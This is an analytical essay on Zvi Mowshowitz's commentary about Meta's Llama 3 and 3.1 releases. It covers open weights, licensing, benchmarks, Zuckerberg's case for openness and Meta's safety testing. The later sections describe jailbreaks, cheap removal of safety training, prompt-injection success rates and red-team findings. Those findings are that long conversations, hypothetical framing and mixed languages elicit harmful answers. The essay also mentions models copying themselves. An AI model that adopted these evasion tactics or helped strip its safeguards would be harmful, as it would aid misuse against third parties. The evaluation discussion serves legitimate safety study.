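# Zvi Mowshowitz on Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 Releases, 2024

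## The two Llama releases of 2024 and Mowshowitz's two posts

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta, the company behind Facebook, trains and offers for download. Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, and Llama 3.1 on July 23. The July release included a model with 405 billion parameters, which Meta presented as the first openly available model to rival the best commercial ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the policy of giving such models away, in April on the Dwarkesh Podcast and in July in an open letter. Critics objected that nobody can take a model back once others have copied it.

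One of those critics was Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. The notes to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution with Mowshowitz as guest, call him an "information hyperprocessor", which is a fair description of his posts on new models. He reads the announcement and the technical report, goes through the benchmark tables, collects users' reactions on social media, and comments on all of it. His April post has two halves, one on the Zuckerberg interview and one on the models. The July post, *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, starts with his conclusions, works through the highlights of Meta's 92-page report, and ends with the open letter, a part he says readers who know the arguments can skip. He tries the models himself but runs no systematic tests, so his judgement of their quality depends heavily on what others reported in the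 first days.

### Open weights, base models and distillation

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the file stays on the developer's servers and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. Meta instead publishes the file, so people can run the model privately and change it without Meta seeing their requests.

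Meta's Llama team describes two stages of training in its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. This produces the base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training, a form of fine-tuning, teaches it to follow instructions. Meta used three fairly standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In rejection sampling, it produces several answers to one prompt, and only the best is used for further training. Direct preference optimization takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Meta applied these methods in six rounds.

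Meta also adds its safety measures during post-training. It published every size in two versions, the base model and an "Instruct" version that had been through post-training. The base model therefore reaches the public without any training in refusing harmful requests, and users can fine-tune the Instruct version further however they like. Mowshowitz welcomed the base model, arguing that safety training was never going to last in a model with open weights anyway.

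Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ragavan Srinivasan of Meta told VentureBeat that the best way to think of the 405B was as a teacher for smaller models. Meta had already used it that way to improve the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models during post-training.

Meta calls the Llama models open source, but it uses the term loosely. Open-source software comes with its source code, so that anyone can inspect the program and rebuild it. Nobody can rebuild Llama from what Meta published, because Meta withheld the training data. It gave only the proportions, which were roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, called that account "somewhat opaque". The licence also restricts who may use the models. When Llama 2 came out on similar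 terms, Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that it was "not a fully open source system", though far more open than the alternatives. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that it comes under a "bespoke commercial license". Mowshowitz calls Meta an "open weights AI company", which is more exact, since Meta gives away the weights.

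### What Meta released

The April release had two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta (2024) called them the best open-source models of their class, "period", and reported training them on more than 15 trillion tokens, seven times as many as it used for Llama 2. They could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, and Meta intended them for use in English. Meta also said it was still training its largest models, which had over 400 billion parameters, and showed benchmark scores from an early version. Mowshowitz's April post therefore reviewed two modest models and anticipated a much bigger one.

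Meta released the larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, on July 23, together with new versions of the 8B and 70B. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) lists improvements in all three models, which could take in 128,000 tokens, handle eight languages, and use outside tools such as a search engine.

Training the 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10²⁵. The total was almost fifty times the computation used for the largest Llama 2 model. Mowshowitz pointed out that it was still below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, the AI safety bill then before California's legislature, so the bill would not have covered the 405B. He presumed the bill would cover the largest model of the next generation.

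Meta also used a calculation to choose the model's size of 405 billion parameters. It trained many small models on small compute budgets and noted which combination of model size and training data gave the lowest error for each budget. It then fitted a curve of the form N\*(C) = A·C^α, where C is the budget and N\* the best number of training tokens, and extended the curve to the budget it planned to spend. This gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. It was a long extrapolation, since the final budget was nearly four thousand times the largest of the small ones, but Meta found that the same approach predicted the finished model's score on a reasoning benchmark quite accurately.

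Meta deliberately trained its small models past the compute-optimal point. The standard formula gives about 200 billion training tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. Meta used up to 15 trillion, some 75 times as many, because the model kept improving and a small model is cheap to run once trained.

Meta chose a standard design over more fashionable ones because it was easier to train reliably, and credited the gains mainly to better data and larger scale. Mowshowitz thought the only "secret sauce" was size, plenty of good data and competent execution. If he was right, the main obstacles to others building an equivalent model were money and chips.

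### The licence

Two of Meta's conditions are relevant to the argument about openness. The first requires a company to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a model's release. A company that passes that number later is unaffected. Meta introduced this condition with Llama 2 and kept it for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

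Meta did change the second condition. The April licence forbade anyone to use Llama or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except Llama 3 and models derived from it. Mitchell's (2024) line-by-line comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, shows that Meta deleted this clause in July. The remaining rule requires a developer who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it to begin the new model's name with "Llama".

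In April, Mowshowitz had expected the coming 400B model to carry the old clause, and feared that American companies would obey it while foreign rivals ignored it and trained on the model anyway. By the time the model appeared, everyone was free to train on it. The change may have made little practical difference, since Willison observed that researchers had mostly been ignoring the ban already. Mowshowitz also saw no reason to think the remaining conditions would stop people, especially those overseas.

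### How good were they?

Mowshowitz thought the three Llama 3.1 models were probably the best open-weights models for their sizes at release. He judged Zuckerberg's claim that open models had become competitive with closed ones to be closer to true than before, but not yet fully true. He ranked the 405B behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in actual use.

Meta's own figures from July 2024 show a closer race. These are three of the tests in its technical report, with scores in per cent:

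| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 46.7 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 80.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |

Meta's report gives a margin of error of more than four points for each of the three large models on HumanEval, so that test cannot separate them. The 405B clearly trails Claude on GPQA but comes out ahead on MATH. Willison put the 405B in the same class as both rivals, based on the benchmarks available on release day.

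Mowshowitz said of the table these figures come from, "Never put too much weight on the benchmarks." Some of his reasons concern Meta's choices. He found the selection of tests odd and the selection of competing models somewhat convenient. For instance, the section on long documents included none of Google's Gemini models, which he thought belonged there. He also complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet belonged in a comparison with the 70B because it cost about as much to run. This complaint is weaker than he makes it sound, because Anthropic had not published the model's size, and elsewhere in the same post he says only that he presumes it.

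His other reasons would apply to any developer. Many of the exams in the report were no longer useful for distinguishing leading models, because all of them scored close to full marks. Others might be contaminated, meaning that their questions or answers were in the training text, so a model could score well from memory. He had also raised this in April, noting that the quantity of Llama 3's training data made contamination a bigger concern than usual. Developers can also tune a model towards a test, deliberately or not. Zuckerberg came to a similar view. In an interview passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he calls many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and prefers to go by what users value in the product.

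Mowshowitz's alternative was to wait for people to report back, and in July he remarked that he had received far fewer responses than after comparable releases from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The responses he did receive were consistent. One user found the 405B surprisingly weak, given how good the 70B already was. Another compared it to Linux on the desktop, saying it had many of the features but most people wouldn't choose it for work, since it couldn't handle images and had a worse API. Some users were more enthusiastic about the base model and liked how coherently it wrote.

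The one systematic source of human opinion, a set of side-by-side comparisons commissioned by Meta, supports only half of Mowshowitz's ranking. As he read the results, the judges clearly preferred GPT-4o to the 405B but did not prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model he used every day. He attributed this to who was asked, and kept using Claude. He therefore had decent evidence for ranking the 405B below GPT-4o, but his ranking of it below Claude relied on his own experience, a handful of early users and some of the benchmarks he distrusted.

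Even people who liked the 405B had trouble running it. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100 chips. Meta fit the model onto a single server by storing most of the numbers less precisely, at one byte each. When Mowshowitz asked the 70B model what he would need to run the 405B at home, it answered that his gaming graphics card might just be enough, which was completely wrong.

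Somebody who only needed answers could get better ones from OpenAI or Anthropic, with less trouble than running the 405B. Mowshowitz thought its weights would appeal to people who had to keep their data private, did not want to depend on a supplier, wanted the base model, or meant to do something the closed providers forbid. That last group included pornographers, criminals, and developers with the respectable aim of training their own models, and he expected the developers to be the main users. He wrote that the practical effect of the 405B would be "to help those behind in AI build AIs."

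Mowshowitz was fine with both releases because he considered a "4-level model", his term for one roughly as capable as GPT-4, essentially safe whatever its users did with it. But he was dismayed by what he took to be Zuckerberg's promise to keep publishing the weights of ever more capable models until somebody stopped him.

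## The arguments: Zuckerberg's reasons for open weights and Mowshowitz's replies

Zuckerberg had sounded more cautious in April. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel's interview with him that came out with Llama 3, he said he was strongly inclined to publish models but had not committed to "releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would hold a model back if its capabilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible. Patel asked what sort of change in Llama 4 or Llama 5 would give him pause. Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract. He said it would depend on whether Meta could mitigate a bad behaviour once it appeared, and he gave the example of social media, where Meta sorts harmful conduct into 18 or 19 categories and builds systems to catch it.

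Patel saw the difficulty with this. Meta runs its own social networks, but anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safety training. He imagined somebody showing a future model a Petri dish and asking why their smallpox sample hadn't grown. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue and moved on to a different danger, that of one institution having far stronger AI than everybody else. Patel later said he wished Meta would write down in advance what findings would stop a release, as other developers had. Zuckerberg called this a "fair point" with regard to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. But he preferred to concentrate on fraud and violence, which he guessed would remain the practical dangers for another generation of models and perhaps two. (Meta did later publish a framework with a definition of "catastrophic" outcomes, which 9to5Mac quoted.)

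The July letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, contains no condition under which Meta would hold a model back. In Cheung's *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg*, which the newsletter The Rundown published with the release, Zuckerberg said that open models would become the standard and that this would be good for the world. Mowshowitz had thought Zuckerberg sounded relatively reasonable in April, but now described him as a "True Believer on a mission". He concluded that Zuckerberg was "pledging fully to plow ahead unless prevented, no matter the situation".

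This is Mowshowitz's inference, since the letter never promises to publish every future model. He partly concedes this when he hopes that the letter is "Cheap Talk". A chief executive who has just released a model has little reason to voice doubts about releasing weights openly until he wants to withhold a model. Zuckerberg did voice doubts a year later, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*.

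### The business case

Zuckerberg's most detailed reason is commercial. Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose software Apple and Google control. They take a share of the revenue and decide which features Meta may offer, and he told Patel that the control over features upset him more. If a handful of companies controlled the best AI through closed models, Meta could end up in the same position, so he thought building its own models was worth the cost.

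Publishing the model brings in outside developers, whose improvements Meta can use. Zuckerberg cited the Open Compute Project as a precedent, through which Meta published the designs of its servers and data centres. Suppliers standardised on those designs, volumes rose, prices fell, and by his account Meta saved billions of dollars. He expected to spend tens of billions on AI, possibly more than a hundred billion, so even a 10% saving from somebody else's discovery would be worth a great deal. Meta also gives up few sales by publishing, because it doesn't make its money from selling access to models. Dean Ball, who welcomed the letter in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, recognised this as the old strategy of "commoditizing your complements", in which a company drives down the price of whatever its own product depends on.

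Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg had contradicted himself. Zuckerberg says Meta can give Llama away because others will have models about as good, but he also says Meta must build Llama at great cost because it can't depend on those others. "Which is it?" Mowshowitz asks. One reader replied in the comments that the good alternatives were all closed, and that the more time developers invested in them, the harder it would become to leave, until network effects locked Meta in as well. An open model that was nearly as good would prevent this, the reader argued. The reply works, because a rival's model can match Llama in quality and still come on terms that Meta would hate.

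Mowshowitz has a better point about Apple. He is right that many people choose Apple because it controls its system tightly, and that they could buy an Android phone if they wanted something more open. He also asked Claude and Llama 3.1 405B which features Apple had blocked, and concluded from their answers that Meta had mostly been trying to track users across apps, avoid Apple's fees or get around its other rules. But two chatbots' answers are weak evidence of what Apple blocked.

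The business case explains why publishing suits Meta, but it doesn't show that publishing is safe. Zuckerberg also acknowledged to Patel that the business case might not hold forever. He said that if the model itself became the product, giving it away would be a "trickier economic calculation".

### Scrutiny and the Linux comparison

The letter begins with the history of Unix. The large technology companies once each sold their own closed version of this operating system. Linux, which anyone could copy and modify, overtook all of these versions and in time became more secure than them. Zuckerberg expects AI to develop in the same way.

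He had explained the security argument to Patel with a thought experiment. Someone who travelled back a year or two, knowing every security hole found since, could break into almost any system, and a very intelligent AI might be able to find such holes itself. He sees open software as society's defence because more people examine and attack it, and when someone finds a fault, banks, hospitals and governments can all install the fix. In the letter he applies this to AI models, arguing that open ones should cause less unintentional harm (harm that the people running the model did not want) because outsiders can inspect and test them.

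Mowshowitz grants that scrutiny is an advantage, but he objects that people may not fix a fault in an AI model once somebody has found it. Linux users want their own machines to be secure. If something goes wrong, it mostly harms them, and they can fix it and try again, so they have every reason to install a repair. The user of an AI model, however, may gain from behaviour that hurts other people. A business whose sales agent earns more by misleading customers has little reason to replace it with an honest version. Mowshowitz also doubts that people will always get a second try with much more capable systems.

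This is his strongest reply to the letter because it gives a specific reason why Linux is a poor guide, but it doesn't refute the whole argument. Ball pointed out that the 405B gave outside researchers their first chance to study a leading model with full access to its internals, and what they learn about making models safe can also help developers of closed models.

### Large defenders and small attackers

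On intentional harm, Zuckerberg's argument rests on the balance of power. He writes that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions will be able to check bad actors because they have more computing power to run the models. He says Meta already protects its social networks this way. The example he gave Patel was election interference by foreign states, which improve their techniques every year, and Meta has to improve its own systems faster.

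Mowshowitz answers that Meta can do this only because its tools are better than its attackers' tools, and it would lose that advantage by giving everyone the same ones. Zuckerberg's remarks in April support him. When Patel asked how open models would stop somebody from causing mayhem, Zuckerberg said that a hacker with a weaker AI would have less success against a system protected by a stronger one, which is an argument for keeping the defender's AI stronger. In the letter, Zuckerberg relies on the defender having more computing power instead of a stronger model. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should assume that more computing power will decide the contest, which Zuckerberg does not explain. Mowshowitz had given a reason for doubt in his April post, where he argued that the attacker picks the place and the method, so a defender with a similar model can cope only if recognising harmful material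 is easier than producing it.

There may also be no defender able to respond. When Patel raised biological weapons, Zuckerberg conceded that he didn't know whether everything worked like computer security, and suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training. In July, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, raised the same objection, telling TIME that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, added that some large actors are authoritarian governments, which could use Llama against their own people, and that poor countries with weak institutions would be least able to defend themselves.

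Mowshowitz gives too little weight to defenders other than Meta. A hospital or small bank has no advanced model of its own, so it has no lead to lose, and a free model could improve its security considerably. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore plausible for spam and some kinds of hacking, but nobody in the exchange offers a comparable reason to expect wide access to help against an engineered disease.

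### China and the theft of models

American critics of open weights worried most about China. Zuckerberg replies in the letter that closing the models "will not work", because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to keep it out. He concludes that if all models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while universities, start-ups and small businesses would go without it.

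Mowshowitz agreed that security at the AI companies was "woefully inadequate" but concluded that they should improve it. He quoted the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, who thought the release of the 405B model was beneficial but rejected this defence of it. Heim argued that a thief would keep the model secret to exploit it, whereas a public release gives it to everyone, including criminals and terrorists who could never have stolen it. He also thought weights were easier to guard than code or ideas, because a file of hundreds of gigabytes is hard to move unnoticed. Arthur Breitman, another commentator Mowshowitz quoted, observed that China had failed to copy several key military technologies, including nuclear submarine propellers.

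Mowshowitz then used Zuckerberg's premise that nobody can protect a model to argue against him. If this is true, any dangerous model that an American company builds will end up with the country's enemies, and probably with everyone else, whatever the company intends. Anyone who believes this should want a way to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Zuckerberg does not want one, so Mowshowitz concluded that he must be assuming that no model will be that dangerous, or that things will turn out well even if one is.

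That argument is reasonable, but Mowshowitz overstates its premise when he attributes to Zuckerberg the claim that it is impossible to keep models from being stolen. The passage TIME quotes from the letter describes how most companies operated in 2024, which they can change.

Zuckerberg also argues that openness helps America lead. Mowshowitz calls this "Obvious Nonsense", since nobody maintains Linux to give America a lead in operating systems. The commenter who had explained the business case thought the patriotic argument contained a coherent claim, that American developers might build so much more on open models than Chinese developers do that America would gain on balance, even though both countries benefit. Neither Zuckerberg nor Mowshowitz offers evidence for or against this claim, and Mowshowitz is too quick to treat it as absurd.

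### Mowshowitz's case for a limit

Mowshowitz's own case starts from the fact that nobody can undo a release. A company that discovers its closed model is dangerous can switch it off, but by the time Meta discovers this about a model it has published, copies are already running on machines Meta does not control. Recovering them would take what Mowshowitz calls "a true dystopian scenario", with somebody monitoring every computer.

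Mowshowitz also worries about harm that nobody intends and that no fault in the model causes. Suppose a company lets its AI agents act without human approval because this is faster. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business. Each decision is sensible by itself, yet people gradually hand over authority they would have preferred to keep. Zuckerberg divides harms into intentional and unintentional, which leads him to look for either a bad actor or a mistake, and this case involves neither. A government could at least order the few developers of closed models to restrict what their agents may do, but with open models it would have to reach every user.

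In his April post, Mowshowitz compared the choice to the one a country faces when a pandemic is on its way: let the disease spread, try to manage it, or suppress it. With Covid-19, he wrote, people found both extremes unacceptable and chose to manage the disease, which "did not go great." For AI, the equivalent of letting the disease spread is publishing everything and trusting that competition leads to a good outcome. Suppression means preventing the release of models above a certain capability. Managing means releasing them and then trying to control what people do with them.

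Mowshowitz was responding to the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who favoured openness but wanted society to make sure it could withstand whatever the released models could do, starting with control over large concentrations of computing power. Mowshowitz thought this was strictly harder than suppression, because governments would need to watch the big data centres either way, and after a release they might also have to watch personal computers and even phones. He added that one of Zuckerberg's own predictions made suppression easier. Zuckerberg had told Patel that energy would soon limit AI, and that nobody had yet built a one-gigawatt data centre, which would use as much power as a sizeable nuclear plant produces. If training a leading model requires a site that large, governments will have few to watch.

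The comparison also shows a weakness in his position. A country that suppresses a virus remains exposed while other countries let it spread. Similarly, a limit that bound only American companies would leave everyone else free to publish model weights, and Mowshowitz says little about how to get other governments to agree.

Mowshowitz does not want to ban open models. Zuckerberg's letter contrasts a world of open models with a world of none, and Mowshowitz calls the second "a fever dream" that few people propose. He wants either an upper bound on how capable open models may be "at a given time", which suggests that the bound could rise as defences improve, or a requirement that open models meet the same safety rules as closed ones. He reasonably complains that Zuckerberg never named a threshold, but his own July post does not name one either.

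### Concentrated power

A limit of this kind would leave the strongest models with a few companies and governments, a drawback Mowshowitz hardly discusses. Zuckerberg told Patel that concentrated AI could prove as dangerous as widespread AI. He worried more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", whether a hostile state or a company, than about an AI system itself doing something bad. Patel found the worry plausible but thought it a reason to keep one's options open, since wide access might prevent a dictatorship or might help a rival catch up at the worst moment. Zuckerberg agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence of his letter three months later. By 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he was calling "balance of power" the foundation of safety.

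Mowshowitz came closest to an answer in April, when he wrote that people say they want a level playing field but depend on the superior strength of America, its allies and certain companies. That may well be true, but it leaves open who would keep those companies in check.

Ball read the letter more generously than Mowshowitz did. He thought Zuckerberg could be motivated by both self-interest and public benefit. He also thought the dispute came down to what AI will become. Zuckerberg expects a new layer of computing, spread through countless products, with some models open and others closed. Many people in AI safety expect the technology to move towards a single superintelligence that does much of the world's productive work by itself. Mowshowitz gave a similar but less kind diagnosis, that people who defend open weights don't really believe AI will ever be more than a tool. Zuckerberg's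 answers to Patel fit this description. He thought physical limits made a sudden runaway in intelligence unlikely, and that intelligence could be separated from consciousness and agency, which made it "a super valuable tool".

Ball was harsher about the safety advocates' record. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had proposed what amounted to a ban on open models much weaker than the 405B, and that a report by the company Gladstone AI for the US State Department had proposed making it a felony to release a model like the 405B. He thought these people now looked "a bit silly", though he allowed that they might be right about the next generation. The criticism doesn't apply to Mowshowitz, who said he expected the 405B to be safe.

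### Where Mowshowitz misread the letter

Mowshowitz's anger at the letter led him to make two mistakes about its contents. He says that Zuckerberg never mentions existential and catastrophic risk, even to dismiss it. Zuckerberg does mention it briefly. His examples of unintentional harm include models that copy themselves and models that pursue a goal so relentlessly that humanity suffers.

Mowshowitz also misplaces Zuckerberg's distinction between small and large actors. He attributes it to the discussion of unintentional harm, but Zuckerberg makes it when discussing intentional harm, as the summary in TIME confirms. This error matters less because Mowshowitz's replies are about deliberate attackers.

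The other mistake weakens Mowshowitz's charge that Zuckerberg ignored the subject, but the letter's treatment of it is still very thin. Zuckerberg gives the same answer to runaway AI as to ordinary faults, that open systems get more scrutiny. Scrutiny may help somebody notice that a published model is dangerous, but nobody can then withdraw the copies. In the letter, Zuckerberg doesn't address that problem or the pressure that competition puts on people to hand over control. He also never says what he would refuse to publish, although Patel had asked him directly three months earlier.

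## The tests: what Meta's safety evaluations could and could not show

With the April release Meta published a model card, a document describing a model's design, training and intended uses. Mowshowitz took its safety section to mean that a model is safe or unsafe only as part of a deployment, a product that somebody runs with particular safeguards, and that its safety depends on what that person wants the safeguards to do. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* for developers similarly calls Llama the "foundational piece" of a system that they design for their own purposes.

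There is a good argument for this idea that doesn't depend on Meta's interests. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* points out that people who misuse a model don't have to reveal what they are doing. A supplier and a fraudster might both ask for a friendly email to a company's accountant, and the model can't tell them apart. Training it to refuse harmful requests will therefore never stop all misuse. But if safety depends on the deployment, a company that publishes weights has to consider every deployment it makes possible, including those it would never approve. Mowshowitz was willing to believe that Meta had developed Llama 3 responsibly if it meant to offer the model the way OpenAI offers GPT-4, but he did not think this made it responsible to publish the weights.

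Mowshowitz sorted Llama's users into three groups. People who use Meta's own assistant on Facebook or Instagram rely on Meta to run it safely, and he assumed Meta had probably done that well enough. Developers who build on Llama and keep its safeguards need them to work even when customers try to get around them. He checked whether anyone had already jailbroken the model, or talked it out of its restrictions, and found that someone had. He didn't blame Meta much for this, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't prevent it either. The remaining users fine-tune the safeguards away or download a copy from someone who has. He assumed Meta's only plan for this group was to hope that the model's full abilities weren't very dangerous.

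### Two studies of uplift

Researchers can test that hope, and in July Meta published its attempts in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and in a paper on computer security, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). *CYBERSECEVAL 3* distinguishes risks to third parties, such as the victims of a hack, from risks to developers who build Llama into their products and to those developers' users.

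The main question about third parties is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with existing tools such as web search. To measure uplift in hacking, Meta recruited 62 of its own employees, 31 with hacking experience and 31 technical staff without it. Each person spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine using the internet but no language model, then an hour on a different machine of similar difficulty using the internet and the 405B. Meta counted how many of four phases each person completed, from scanning the network to taking full control.

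The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22%, and were about nine minutes faster on the phases they completed both times. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice took full control of a machine in either hour.

Meta's main paper calls this "insignificant uplift", which is easy to misread as no uplift. Wan and colleagues more carefully acknowledge that they had fewer participants than they wanted, and that success rates varied so much that the study could detect only a large effect. Everybody used the model in the second hour, after an hour of practice, so practice may explain some of the novices' improvement. The machines were also easy ones. The study is decent evidence that the 405B didn't turn novices into capable hackers, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

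In its test of chemical and biological weapons risks, Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet. The remaining teams also had Llama 3, which Meta connected to web search, hundreds of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success.

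Meta found no significant uplift, including when it analyzed the results by model (70B and 405B) or by type of plan (chemical and biological). It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk. Meta used a preliminary study to check that it would have enough participants, but it published neither the number of teams nor their scores, so outsiders can't work out how large an effect the study might have missed.

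### Phishing, malicious code and prompt injection

Mowshowitz was puzzled by Meta's results on spear-phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to a particular victim. In Meta's simulation, the 70B model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the larger 405B in only 14%. He wondered whether the 70B did better because it was also the judge. The 70B simulated the victim too, so in its own attempts the same model was attacker, victim and judge.

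Wan and colleagues checked the judge's ratings against those of four people, who rated a small sample of conversations without knowing which model had written them. Their persuasiveness ratings correlated closely with the judge's (0.89). On a five-point scale, they gave the 405B an average of 2.62 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. This gives some support to the judge's ratings, but doesn't show whether the simulated victims responded as real people would. Mowshowitz asked Llama and Claude about the success rates, and both responses described them as typical of real attacks. But how often one language model fools another is a poor guide to how often it would fool a person.

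Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama was unlikely to add to the phishing risk from models people could already use. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is weak support for this, because OpenAI can cut off a fraudster and Meta can't. Qwen 2 72B is better support, because it has open weights and succeeded significantly more often than the 405B.

Meta also had Llama attack a Windows machine on its own, in 20 runs with the 70B and 23 with the 405B. The models were good at identifying which services the machine was running, but all their attempts to exploit a weakness failed.

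Mowshowitz also discussed figures on risks to developers. When Meta asked the models to run malicious code in an attached code interpreter, the 405B complied 10.4% of the time and the 70B 3.8%. Prompt injection, in which someone gives the model text meant to override its developer's instructions, succeeded against the 405B 21.7% of the time. The 10.4% figure is uncertain because Wan and colleagues give 1% for the 405B on what seems to be the same set of prompts, and neither paper explains the difference.

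A company needs such figures to decide how far to trust Llama inside a product. They matter much less when a criminal runs a private copy and wants the model to comply. The same is true of Meta's tests of how often Llama broke its safety policies or refused harmless requests, which used more than 4,000 prompts per language or capability. Mowshowitz couldn't make sense of those results. Meta had hidden the names of the competing models, on the grounds that outsiders couldn't reproduce the numbers.

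### Which model did the testers have?

Mowshowitz objected that a test of uplift is informative only if the testers have the model without its safety training, since the public will have that version. Ideally, they should also be able to fine-tune it and add scaffolding, software that helps a model plan, use tools and act on the results. He wrote that Meta had to test "the thing you are irreversibly causing to exist", not what people could do with it in a room that day.

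Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task unaided, 21% succeed with a model that refuses most of their requests, and 35% succeed with an unrestricted copy of the same model. A test with the refusing model would show an uplift of 1 percentage point, but releasing the weights would produce an uplift of 15 points, because anyone could then use the unrestricted version. Even a test with the unrestricted model could miss this effect. With 31 people in each group, about 6 would succeed unaided and 11 with the model, and that difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

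Meta used different versions of Llama in different studies. For phishing, Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" models because they wanted to measure what Llama could do without safety training limiting it. That is what Mowshowitz was asking for. The hacking study with employees and the automated attack tests both used an "unmoderated" 405B, but the paper never defines the word. It could mean a model without safety training, or the ordinary Instruct model without a separate filter. A published exchange in which the model readily lists a type of printer's weaknesses for a participant doesn't settle the question, since the ordinary Llama models also tended to comply with requests for help with the early, less serious stages of an attack.

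*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the tools that Meta added for its study of chemical and biological weapons but does not disclose whether the model had been through safety training. This omission matters most in this study because the possible harm is greatest and a safety-trained model is especially likely to refuse such requests. If the teams had the ordinary Instruct model, Meta may mostly have measured how well it refuses.

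Mowshowitz said he would count the results only if the testers had a deliberately unsafe version of the model, and even then only partially. He could have checked whether the phishing study met this condition, because Meta released the security paper on the same day as the model and his own post quotes a Meta researcher mentioning the paper. His conclusion that the tests taught people little is therefore too harsh on the phishing study. It may or may not be fair to the hacking study, and his complaint about the weapons study stands until Meta says which model the teams used.

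His points about scaffolding and fine-tuning were better supported. In Meta's favour, the weapons teams did have useful tools. But the automated attacks used a simple setup without advanced prompting, and Wan and colleagues cite Naptime, a Google project whose scaffolding improved models' scores on an earlier version of their benchmark by up to 20 times. They leave such scaffolding, and fine-tuning a model for a particular attack, to future evaluations.

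Mowshowitz also suspected that Meta's red team, which tried to elicit harmful behaviour from the model before release, had worked only with prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* largely confirms this, since Meta had the team concentrate on prompts as the more realistic form of attack. The team found that long conversations produced more harmful answers than single questions, and that calling a request hypothetical or mixing languages could also help elicit them. These findings are useful to a developer whose customers can only send prompts, but someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need such tricks.

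### Saxe's reply and the guard tools

Outside researchers had found that Llama 3's safety training was cheap to remove, and one of them, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, raised this when the 405B came out. Mowshowitz quotes the reply from Joshua Saxe of Meta, who co-wrote the security paper. Saxe said he respected the concern and that Meta "showed our work" by publishing its evaluations. He also pointed to three guard tools that Meta was releasing or improving.

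The most important safeguard is Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that checks both the user's request and Llama's answer for harmful content. In Meta's tests, it reduced violations of the safety policies by 65% on average. With both checks switched on, violations in English fell by 86%, but refusals of harmless requests roughly doubled. Prompt Guard looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a collection it hadn't trained on, but only 71.4% of instructions hidden in other material such as documents. Code Shield scans model-written code for common security mistakes.

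These tools protect a business that wants its customer-service bot to behave. They can also restrain a malicious customer who rents Llama from a cloud company, provided the company runs them. Wan and colleagues address several of their recommendations to such companies. But as Mowshowitz put it, "You cannot force people to use it," and someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the tools out.

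Meta's evaluations gave Saxe a better answer to Ladish than its tools did. Meta ran the phishing test on models without safety training, so removing that training would not invalidate the result. Mowshowitz doesn't discuss this point. He already thought the 405B model was safe enough, and worried more that Meta would run similar tests on a dangerous successor and miss the danger.

### Meta's later rules for testing

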